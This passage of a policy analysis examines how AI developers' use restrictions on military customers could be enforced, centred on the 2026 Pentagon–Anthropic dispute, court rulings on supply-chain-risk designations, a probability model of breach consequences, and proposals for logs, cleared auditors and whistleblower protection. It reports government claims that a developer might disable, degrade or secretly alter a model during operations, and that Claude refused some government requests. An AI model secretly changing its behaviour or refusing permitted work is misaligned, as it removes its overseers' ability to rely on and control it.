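Between 2016 and mid-2021, NSO cut off five customers, which cost it $100 million in revenue, according to The Jerusalem Post. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, an article first published by TechCrunch, reports that NSO suspended or terminated six more in 2022 and 2023, losing $57 million, and dropped one in 2024. That is roughly a dozen customers in eight years. The pace rose after the US government put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, so pressure on the supplier may have mattered as much as its contract.

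Outside investigators found much more misuse than the 2020 reviews suggest. In July 2021 a group of more than 80 journalists began publishing findings from a leak of over 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's clients had selected in at least ten countries. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* reports that the journalists documented numerous misuses, though a number's presence on the list doesn't prove that a client hacked the phone. Amnesty International's laboratory found that, days after the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered, someone hacked the phone of his fiancée, Hatice Cengiz. NSO denied that its technology was used against Khashoggi or the relatives the journalists named.

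NSO wrote that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of customers' uses of Pegasus. That figure is a poor measure of misuse because the spyware works secretly and most targets never learn that it was used on them.

In December 2024 a federal judge in California also held NSO liable for hacking about 1,400 phones through WhatsApp. The ruling concerned NSO's conduct towards WhatsApp, and the judge didn't decide which customers had broken their contracts.

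NSO doesn't name the customers it drops, so it is hard to match the terminations to the abuses. When Human Rights Watch asked about an attack on the phone of its employee Lama Fakih, NSO replied that it had seen no evidence that an existing customer was responsible. Human Rights Watch (2022) noted that a former customer might have done it, or that NSO might have relied on incomplete information, since its investigations depend on the customer's cooperation.

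### Who discovered the misuse

Journalists with inside sources prompted Microsoft to cut off service, and outsiders prompted 11 of NSO's 12 reviews in 2020. The Microsoft case is weaker evidence that suppliers depend on outsiders to learn of misuse, because a supplier that catches a customer privately may never announce it. NSO's count also covers reports made through the company's internal channels.

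An AI developer would probably get fewer tips about misuse than Microsoft or NSO did. Pegasus can leave traces on a victim's phone for a laboratory to examine, but a person whose letter an army analyst has turned into a file using AI has no such evidence. An official who told a newspaper about a classified programme could go to prison. The developer's logs would therefore matter more than Microsoft's or NSO's did, but Anthropic got no logs from the Pentagon's version of Claude.

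Microsoft and NSO also withdrew service from customers that had little legal power over them. Microsoft is American and its customer was Israeli, while NSO sold mostly to governments outside Israel. An American developer that withdraws service from the Pentagon is subject to US law.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth named one of those laws, the Defense Production Act, when he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he threatened either to declare the company a supply chain risk or to use the Act to make it adapt Claude to the military's needs. Claude was then the only AI model on the military's classified systems, and a defence official told Axios, "we need them and we need them now."

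The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that it lets the president put a defence order ahead of a company's other orders, which the government does routinely. It also lets him require a company to accept and perform a contract, and lets him allocate services on whatever conditions he considers necessary, but these two powers are largely untested.

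How far the government's powers reach depends on what it demands. If it wanted Claude without the usage policy, it would argue that it was asking for the same model on different terms. Anthropic would reply that it doesn't sell Claude on those terms to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government here. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because the result looks much more like a new product.

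He doesn't discuss a third demand, that a developer keep supplying a model it wants to withdraw. That demand would probably be the easiest of the three to justify, since the government would be asking for something the company already makes. A regulation lets a company reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and the developer could argue that its use restrictions are among those terms. But the Commerce Department can override the right to reject an order.

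Disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to block the order within days. Even a doubtful threat to issue such an order can therefore work. When Hegseth made his threat, Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, so any later order would need a further extension.

Hegseth never carried out this threat, and excluded Anthropic instead. But he and President Trump didn't let the company leave immediately. Hegseth announced that it would keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump warned that if it wasn't helpful during that period, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences. Amodei had offered to help with the move, so it isn't known what would have happened if Anthropic had refused.

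Tillipman concludes that developers may be unable to terminate contracts for national security work. The Washington Post reported in March that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Amodei ordered them to stop using it. The Post attributed the statement to one unnamed person, but it is consistent with Trump's earlier public threats. The Pentagon might not have needed any special power, since Anthropic couldn't shut down the models already running there. Officials could have kept using them and left the company to sue for compensation.

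This dependence lasts for months. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing the company's technology, according to MeriTalk.

### Whether a supplier should be able to switch off a military system

Michael wrote in the memo justifying Anthropic's exclusion that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it believed someone had crossed its red lines. This danger is serious whichever side is right about the red lines, because soldiers may be relying on the system when it stops, and a developer that can't see the operation can't know how its decision will affect them.

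However, the claim did not hold up in the lawsuit as a description of Anthropic. Michael repeated it in a declaration on 17 March but left it out of his next one a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. The district court found no evidence for either fear, and noted that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal appeals court reviewing a separate exclusion order was more receptive to the Pentagon's view of the risk.

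The Pentagon's choice of supplier is also hard to explain by a fear of shutdowns alone. If OpenAI controls its safety stack as it says, it has more technical power than Anthropic had to block a request during an operation. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they remove the risk of a mid-operation shutdown, but under those terms OpenAI keeps its power to block requests and is only less likely to use it.

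Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but not that it may keep a veto once the military has built the company's product into its systems. This argument is good against a supplier that adds a restriction at that stage, but weaker against Anthropic, whose two bans were in its policy for Pentagon work from the start.

A contract could reduce the danger by requiring notice before a cut-off. But if the Pentagon needs six months to replace a model, six months' notice would also let the forbidden use continue for six more months. For surveillance, the developer could avoid that delay by suspending only the office responsible, as Microsoft did, because an office that compiles files on Americans can usually lose its accounts without endangering troops. But a system that breaks the ban on autonomous weapons may be one that soldiers are relying on in combat, so the developer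 would be least free to withdraw its service where a breach could kill someone.

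## How the government can punish a developer that insists on its limits

A developer considering suing an agency or cutting off its service also has to weigh how the government might respond. The main evidence is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, during a dispute over whether the Pentagon would keep accepting two of Anthropic's restrictions. Nobody had shown that officials had broken either restriction.

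### From the demand to the removal order

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its two red lines. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael began emailing each other draft language in December, and in January Hegseth's memo made the Pentagon's demand department policy.

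On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. He named the Defense Production Act as the alternative.

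Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He added that the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would bar a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

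Other agencies obeyed within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

The Pentagon wrote down its reasons afterwards. Michael dated his four-page risk memo 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, though it told an appeals court that one of the determinations didn't reach it until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026). On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying he thought they were "very close here".

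On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. (Bot Mutiny dates the order to 6 March.) On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two statutes, each with its own procedure for judicial review.

### Two laws with different definitions

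A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on national security grounds. Two laws provide for it. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from a time when Congress worried that an enemy could attack the military's networks through one of its technology suppliers around the world. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which other agencies can use too. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sets out the 2018 act's terms in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049.

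| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
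| What the secretary must do | Consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | Make the same written finding, and hear the supplier first unless the matter is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | District court in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, the only court that can hear such a case |

The difference matters most when a developer states its limits openly. Suppose a developer tells the army that it has trained its model to refuse to list the people at a protest. Section 3252 hardly fits, because the developer isn't an obvious adversary and the army knew about the refusal when it bought the model. The 2018 Act covers anyone, so the outcome depends on what "manipulate" means. Training the model to refuse counts as manipulation if the word covers any deliberate shaping, but not if it requires deception, because the developer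 disclosed the refusal.

Neither law supports everything the government announced on 27 February. Lawfare explains that a government-wide ban under the 2018 Act would also need exclusion orders from the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence, after 30 days' notice to Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with the company.

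The Justice Department also described the section 3252 designation in much narrower terms than Hegseth had. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, summarises the department's position that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could also use it, on the department's account, under a general licence as a tool for writing software that would run on a military system.

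### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation on 26 March while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and set the designation aside.

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, and doesn't apply to a company that argues openly about its contract terms. A supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly refusing a term. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He wrote that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The department's rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

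She concluded that the security rationale was probably a pretext. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the two bans already in place, and it recorded no supply chain concern until 2 March. Michael's "very close" email came the day after the designation. Later events also make it unlikely that the government expected Anthropic to sabotage its software. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

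On free speech, Lin relied on the government's own statement, written by Michael, that the risk grew partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin didn't accept this, partly because government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, which would have made the company a risk even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

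Her ruling protects Anthropic from the punishment, but it doesn't protect the restrictions, because the Pentagon can still stop using Claude and end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they ruled for the Pentagon by 2 to 1.

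Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in its neutral sense, as when a potter manipulates clay. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and more than once those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority thought this was ample support for finding a risk.

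Anthropic replied that it has no remote switch for a model the Pentagon is already running. The majority answered that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic will decide in training how each one behaves.

The majority held that any failure to hear Anthropic in advance was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had rejected its arguments on 3 June. Lin had found that the errors under section 3252 were not harmless, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information. The majority also allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" without examining how each contractor used Claude.

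Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's passage on free speech. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. The Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement in July 2025 even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. Talks continued after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

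This timeline is good evidence that advocacy alone didn't provoke the Pentagon. It doesn't rule out that the publicity mattered, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Lin put the burden of proof on the government, which had to show that it would have done the same without the criticism, while the D.C. majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

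Under the majority's reasoning, a developer can campaign freely for limits on military AI, but the First Amendment doesn't protect it from exclusion if it insists on those limits as terms of sale.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" together with the statute's neighbouring terms, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress didn't mean the law to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. At the hearing in May, she said she saw no evidence of maliciousness by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Because she thought the statute didn't authorise the exclusion, she didn't decide the free speech claim.

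The text gives some support to both readings. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" where section 3252 has "an adversary" and "subvert", which suggests it wanted a broader law. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. But every developer decides in training what its model will and won't do. If that is manipulation, every developer could be a supply chain risk, and the main protection left is the requirement that the secretary find exclusion necessary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary and argues that Congress's own words show it had different threats in mind.

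### The Pentagon's reasons for a clean break

The Pentagon can make its case without assuming that Anthropic is malicious. A model's behaviour depends on how its developer trains it, whereas a rifle works the same way whatever its maker thinks of the war. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, with principles such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Nobody can be sure how Claude will apply those principles in a situation that no tester thought of, which may arise during an operation.

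The department's position also had some basis in experience, since Claude had refused some government requests, though the best-documented refusals came from the commercial version. The D.C. majority wrote that the dispute over Claude's use in an operation abroad left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that Eric Hamilton, a lawyer for the government, told Lin's court that Anthropic might go beyond raising concerns and alter the software so that it wouldn't work as the Pentagon expected.

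Contractors build Claude into the products they sell to the military, so letting Anthropic's own agreement lapse wouldn't have removed the risk. The Pentagon had to exclude Claude from subcontracts too. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could have dealt with subcontractors, but the 2018 Act lets the department do so directly.

The argument is most convincing about future versions. When the Pentagon tests a new Claude model, it finds only the refusals its testers look for, and declining every new version would leave the military with an ageing model.

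That argument is much less convincing as a reason to exclude Anthropic while keeping its competitors. The government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the Pentagon accepted a similar dependence when it turned to OpenAI. Anthropic differed because it had named two uses it wouldn't support. A buyer may reasonably feel safer with a supplier that has agreed to every lawful use, but a supplier that planned to tamper with its model secretly would make the same agreement.

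### Appeals and the position now

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians support the request.

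The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. In California, the government appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked the appeals court there to wait for the D.C. decision. The two sides do not seem to have settled.

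For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling stops the government from enforcing the section 3252 designation and stops the agencies she ruled against from carrying out the president's ban.

### What a developer risks by enforcing a restriction

Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by multiple billions of dollars. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. By the company's figures, the punishment could have cost it at least ten times the value of the agreement.

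That estimate assumes that contractors would have obeyed Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which the government no longer defends. The remaining exclusion should cost Anthropic much less. The government also pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown since the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

Some of the damage didn't depend on whether the order was valid, however. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. A developer can suffer such losses within days, even if it wins its case months later.

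A developer is likely to gain little by comparison from enforcing a restriction, since a court would probably award little money and couldn't order the agency to stop. A developer that cares only about revenue would therefore overlook most breaches. One that has promised its staff and customers to keep certain limits has more reason to act, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand even though it knew about the threat.

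A developer's legal risk may depend on how it enforces a restriction. On the D.C. majority's reading, a classifier that blocks a forbidden search arguably manipulates the product to deny the Pentagon a function, and the definition makes no exception for refusals that the contract permits. A complaint or lawsuit doesn't change the model, so it fits the definition less well. But even asking a question carries some risk. The majority counted the dispute over the overseas operation against Anthropic, although Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

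A developer that caught officials breaking a signed term would be in a somewhat better position than Anthropic was, because it would be holding the Pentagon to an existing promise. The department would struggle to explain why a term it had accepted threatened national security. But that might not be enough to protect the developer. Anthropic's two bans had applied to Pentagon work for two years, and officials found no supply chain risk in them until the company refused to drop them.

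Competition further weakens the developer's position. OpenAI accepted contract language allowing "all lawful purposes" three days after Hegseth told Amodei about his other vendors, and Google accepted similar language in April. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

These deals don't prove that fear changed any developer's terms. OpenAI had signed contract documents with the Pentagon on 6 February, three weeks before the government moved against Anthropic, and Hegseth's January memo had already told every supplier what he wanted. Three days after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced a new ban on intentional domestic surveillance, so a developer that accepts "all lawful purposes" may still be able to bargain over narrower protections. Google's weaker wording came after the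 designation and fits the fear explanation better, but it could also mean that Google cared less about the restrictions.

There is little direct evidence about whether developers have become less willing to enforce the terms they did obtain. None appears to have publicly accused the Pentagon of a breach since February, but there may have been no breach, or a company may have raised one in private.

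The D.C. Circuit lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Pentagon. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed one of the fifteen in their personal capacities, and trade associations filed another, but no rival developer is on the list. This may be a sign that rivals fear being punished too, though companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to stay out of a competitor's lawsuit. The trade associations told Judge Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and presumed the example was meant for other AI companies and defence contractors.

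Anthropic insisted on its limits when the military had no other AI model on its classified systems. Several suppliers now have agreements for that work, so a developer that invokes a restriction would probably be easier to replace than Anthropic was.

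## What would probably follow a breach, and which provisions would change that

Fear of exclusion is only one reason an official could break a use restriction without consequences. The wording may not cover what the official did, and the developer may never find out. The Pentagon has often failed to enforce its cybersecurity clauses, even though they meet the five conditions of enforcement much better than AI use restrictions do.

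| Condition | Cybersecurity clauses | AI use restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| A testable standard | 110 listed requirements and a numerical score | Often words such as "mass", "intentionally" or "appropriate"; a ban on a named agency is clearer |
| Someone who can observe the conduct | The contractor's staff, and government assessors with a right to inspect | Officials, and sometimes the developer's cleared staff |
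| A reason to report it | A relator's share of 15% to 30% of the money recovered | No reward, and a risk to the witness's career |
| A forum to judge it | Federal courts, often with the Justice Department as plaintiff | A contracting officer and then a board or court; under an OT, whatever the parties agreed |
| A sanction | Triple damages and a penalty for each false claim | Probably small damages, or a cut-off if the developer controls the service |

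Self-attestations about use restrictions would tend to become inaccurate for the same reasons as those about cybersecurity: finding out the facts costs money, and an honest answer may be embarrassing. The made-up licence count that an official gave 4DD suggests that government buyers' attestations can be inaccurate too.

Insiders and government assessors started most of the known cybersecurity cases. Breaches of AI restrictions would probably be discovered in similar ways, because few customers report themselves, and discovery is likely to take a long time. LOGZONE's false score stood for 28 months even though the Pentagon had the right to inspect. A developer investigating a classified search would start with less evidence and have no right to inspect.

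In the cybersecurity cases, the government had leverage because it was suing companies that depended on it for money. A developer suing over a breach would have less, because the government would be its paying customer and may be able to exclude it from defence work, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

Whistleblowers also get no reward for reporting a breach of a use restriction, because the breach usually produces no money to share. An engineer with a security clearance who reports a forbidden search would receive nothing, whereas the whistleblower in the ILC Dover case will receive $2.35 million.

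### A model of the chance of consequences

Suppose an official has broken the restriction that the developer meant to impose. A consequence here means a ruling, a payment or a loss of service. Its probability is the product of four chances:

chance of a consequence = wording × knowledge × action × remedy

Each factor is the chance that one step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent. Knowledge combines two of the five conditions, the observer and the reason to report, because an observer who does not report a breach does not help the developer. Remedy combines the forum and the sanction. Action is not one of the five conditions. It is included because a developer may have reason to fear its government customer, while the van firm had no reason to fear its own.

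Nobody has measured these chances for AI contracts. The values below are illustrative.

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording: the term covers the use | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Knowledge: someone able to act learns of it | 0.02 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Action: they choose to act | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Remedy: a forum or a cut-off gives a result | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Product | 0.00004 | 0.252 | 6,300 |

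With every factor low, about one breach in 25,000 has a consequence. With every factor high, about one in four does.

For wording, the low value represents a term that forbids only what the Pentagon considers unlawful, and the high value represents a ban on a named user. For knowledge, the low value represents a system whose logs the developer never sees, and the high value represents one that runs on the developer's own servers. The value for action never exceeds one half, because even a committed developer risks losing its contract if it acts. For remedy, the low value represents an OT with no dispute clause and secret evidence, and the high value represents a developer that has the legal right to suspend an account and can do so itself.

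Knowledge affects the result most because it varies most between kinds of deployment. It would still have the largest effect if its low value were 0.08 instead of 0.02. But if the other three factors stayed low, raising knowledge to 0.7 would still leave only about one breach in 700 with a consequence.

### An open breach and a disputed one

In the first case, the army office uses a model on the developer's own unclassified cloud. The contract forbids compiling files on private citizens, but an analyst attaches letters from the public and openly asks for a file on each writer. Reasonable guesses might be 0.9 for wording, 0.6 for knowledge, 0.5 for action and 0.8 for remedy, which multiply to 0.216, or about one in five. A classifier would probably flag the request, somebody might read the flag, and the developer could block the account that day.

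The weakest factor in this case is the developer's willingness to act. If it rose to 0.9, the result would be 39%. A rule that stopped the developer's staff from reading requests would lower the result, to under 4% if it cut the knowledge factor to 0.1.

In the second case, a military command uses an integrator's platform on a classified network to search bought location data for every phone that was at a mosque in Tulsa on one day. The contract bans "intentional" surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon would deny that the search is surveillance. The developer has no logs, and the evidence may be a state secret. Multiplying probabilities of 0.3 for wording, 0.05 for knowledge, 0.2 for action and 0.1 for remedy gives about a one in 3,300 chance of enforcement.

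This figure is similar to the estimated settlement rate for non-compliant defence contractors only by coincidence. That rate covers contractors over five years, while this figure is a guess about a single search.

A long-running programme gives the developer more opportunities to discover a breach, but these opportunities are not independent, because the same missing log would hide every search. If the command ran a thousand such searches, the chance of at least one consequence would therefore be much lower than the 26% or so that would follow if each search had an independent 0.0003 chance of leading to one.

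### Definitions that a reviewer could apply

Clearer definitions would raise the chance that the wording covers the use. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, contains language that a contract could copy even if the bill never passes. It replaces "mass surveillance" with a list of acts. The Pentagon could not use AI to query or analyse information about a US person in the United States for the purpose of:

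- identifying the person across datasets
- tracking the person or mapping their habits and movements over time
- analysing their contacts and associations
- giving them a risk score
- putting them in a watchlist or dossier
- selecting them for investigation.

Under the list, the number of people affected no longer matters. The files on letter writers would count as dossiers, and following one American's phone for a month would count as tracking. The list also fits the mosque search much better than the word "surveillance" does, because it covers analysis of data the government already holds.

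Exceptions cover cyber defence, people who consent, and protecting forces from a "specific, credible, and articulable threat". An officer hunting a suspected spy near a base could use the last exception, but not to watch the whole town. Another exception covers activity that federal law expressly authorises and that has a documented reason. The drafting leaves unclear whether this exception applies to the whole list or only to selecting someone for investigation. A contract that copied the language should settle that point.

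The list also shares one weakness with OpenAI's text, because whether a search is a breach still depends on its purpose. Negotiators could reduce this problem by requiring users to record a purpose before running any search that returns information about Americans. A missing or false entry would then be a breach in itself.

Contracts also need to define human control precisely. Laperruque warns of systems with a "human in loop in name only". He cites Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose users spent less than a minute reviewing each AI-generated target. One user called their contribution a "stamp of approval". A contract could require reviewers to see the evidence for each target, have the authority to reject the target, and record a reason for approving it.

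### Protected logs and a cleared auditor

A developer that can't read classified requests could still insist that someone keep a log of them. The log should record each request and answer, the account, the time and the stated purpose. A body other than the office using the model should hold it. The software can also add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that the codes no longer match if someone later deletes or alters a line. The body holding the log should keep it for at least six years, the period a company has to file a claim under the Contract Disputes Act.

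An independent auditor with a security clearance could then check the log on the government's network. To keep operations secret, the auditor could tell the developer only which clause an office had broken and how often, which would be enough for the developer to complain.

Random checks would detect a programme of forbidden requests more easily than a single forbidden search. If one request in a thousand is forbidden and the auditor reads a thousand at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 63%. If only ten in a million are forbidden, reading 10,000 at random gives a chance of about 10%. The auditor would therefore need a classifier to pick out suspicious requests, as well as a random sample to show what the classifier misses.

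Gillibrand's bill would require logs and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review" before the Pentagon deployed AI for lethal targeting or several other sensitive purposes. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill has a similar rule for weapons, under which systems would have to keep records of target selection data and logic (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). After a strike like the one at Minab, such records could help investigators establish what part an AI model played, but neither proposal would give the developer access to them.

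### What protects contractor staff who report misuse

A cleared employee may see a breach before any auditor does. Under 10 U.S.C. 4701, a defence contractor or subcontractor may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of the following:

- gross mismanagement of a Pentagon contract or gross waste of Pentagon money
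- an abuse of authority relating to a Pentagon contract
- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to such a contract
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The law protects reports to Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, a court, and managers whose job is to investigate misconduct, but not reports to a newspaper. An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the inspector general, and can sue in federal court if the department refuses relief or takes too long. A similar law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers employees of civilian agencies' contractors.

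An engineer who reports illegal surveillance done with the model would have a good claim to protection. A report of a lawful search that only breaks the contract is harder to fit into the law's list of protected disclosures. The closest category is abuse of authority, which the law defines to include an arbitrary use of authority inconsistent with the successful performance of a contract. The Pentagon could argue that a search serving a military purpose was not arbitrary.

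The protection is weaker for work on intelligence programmes. Section 4701 excludes the intelligence agencies and their contractors. Another law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, protects those contractors' staff if they report to specified officials or the congressional intelligence committees, but it leaves enforcement to the president instead of the courts. Employees who report also risk losing their security clearances. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally refused to review the merits of a decision to revoke a clearance, and a reviewer whose job requires one cannot return to work without it.

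A contract could make reporting easier without changing any of these laws. It could name a cleared manager at the developer and an official at the inspector general's office who may receive reports about the programme. It could also state that a breach of the listed restrictions is inconsistent with performance of the contract, which would strengthen the argument that a breach is an abuse of authority. The developer could offer its own reward for reports to the cleared manager, though it might lose a customer because of such a report.

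Congress may also examine the problem. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, its defence bill would direct the Comptroller General to assess the Pentagon's use of non-disclosure agreements and to study whistleblower protections in the department, although a study would not itself protect anyone.

### Referral to an inspector general

Even if a developer learns of a breach, it may prefer to keep quiet. A clause could remove that choice by requiring either party, or the auditor, to refer a suspected breach to the Pentagon's inspector general within, say, ten days. The referral would then be routine, and the Pentagon would have less reason to regard it as hostile.

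The inspector general can read classified records and question officials, so a referral would also help establish what happened. But inspectors general make recommendations and can't order an office to stop. They usually judge conduct against laws and policies. The Pentagon should therefore also issue the restriction as an internal instruction to the offices that use the model, so that breaching the contract would break the department's own rules.

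The Pentagon inspector general's office is not fully independent either. By law, the defense secretary can stop an investigation that involves operational plans, intelligence or certain other sensitive matters if national security requires it, but must explain the decision to Congress. The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others.

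The administration has meanwhile made it riskier for developers to act on a breach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Pentagon and other national security agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memo's policies. The directive also covers the agencies' subcontractors. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the targets as AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, and CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes them as companies that repeatedly limit such use.

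The memo's text is narrower than these summaries. Its policies forbid companies from holding the power to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that troops depend on, but they do not mention asking for a contract term or complaining about a breach. A developer that reported one suspected breach to an inspector general would have a good argument that the rule does not apply. But the agency would be the first to decide whether it does, and could still end the contract for convenience.

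### Remedies that an OT could contain

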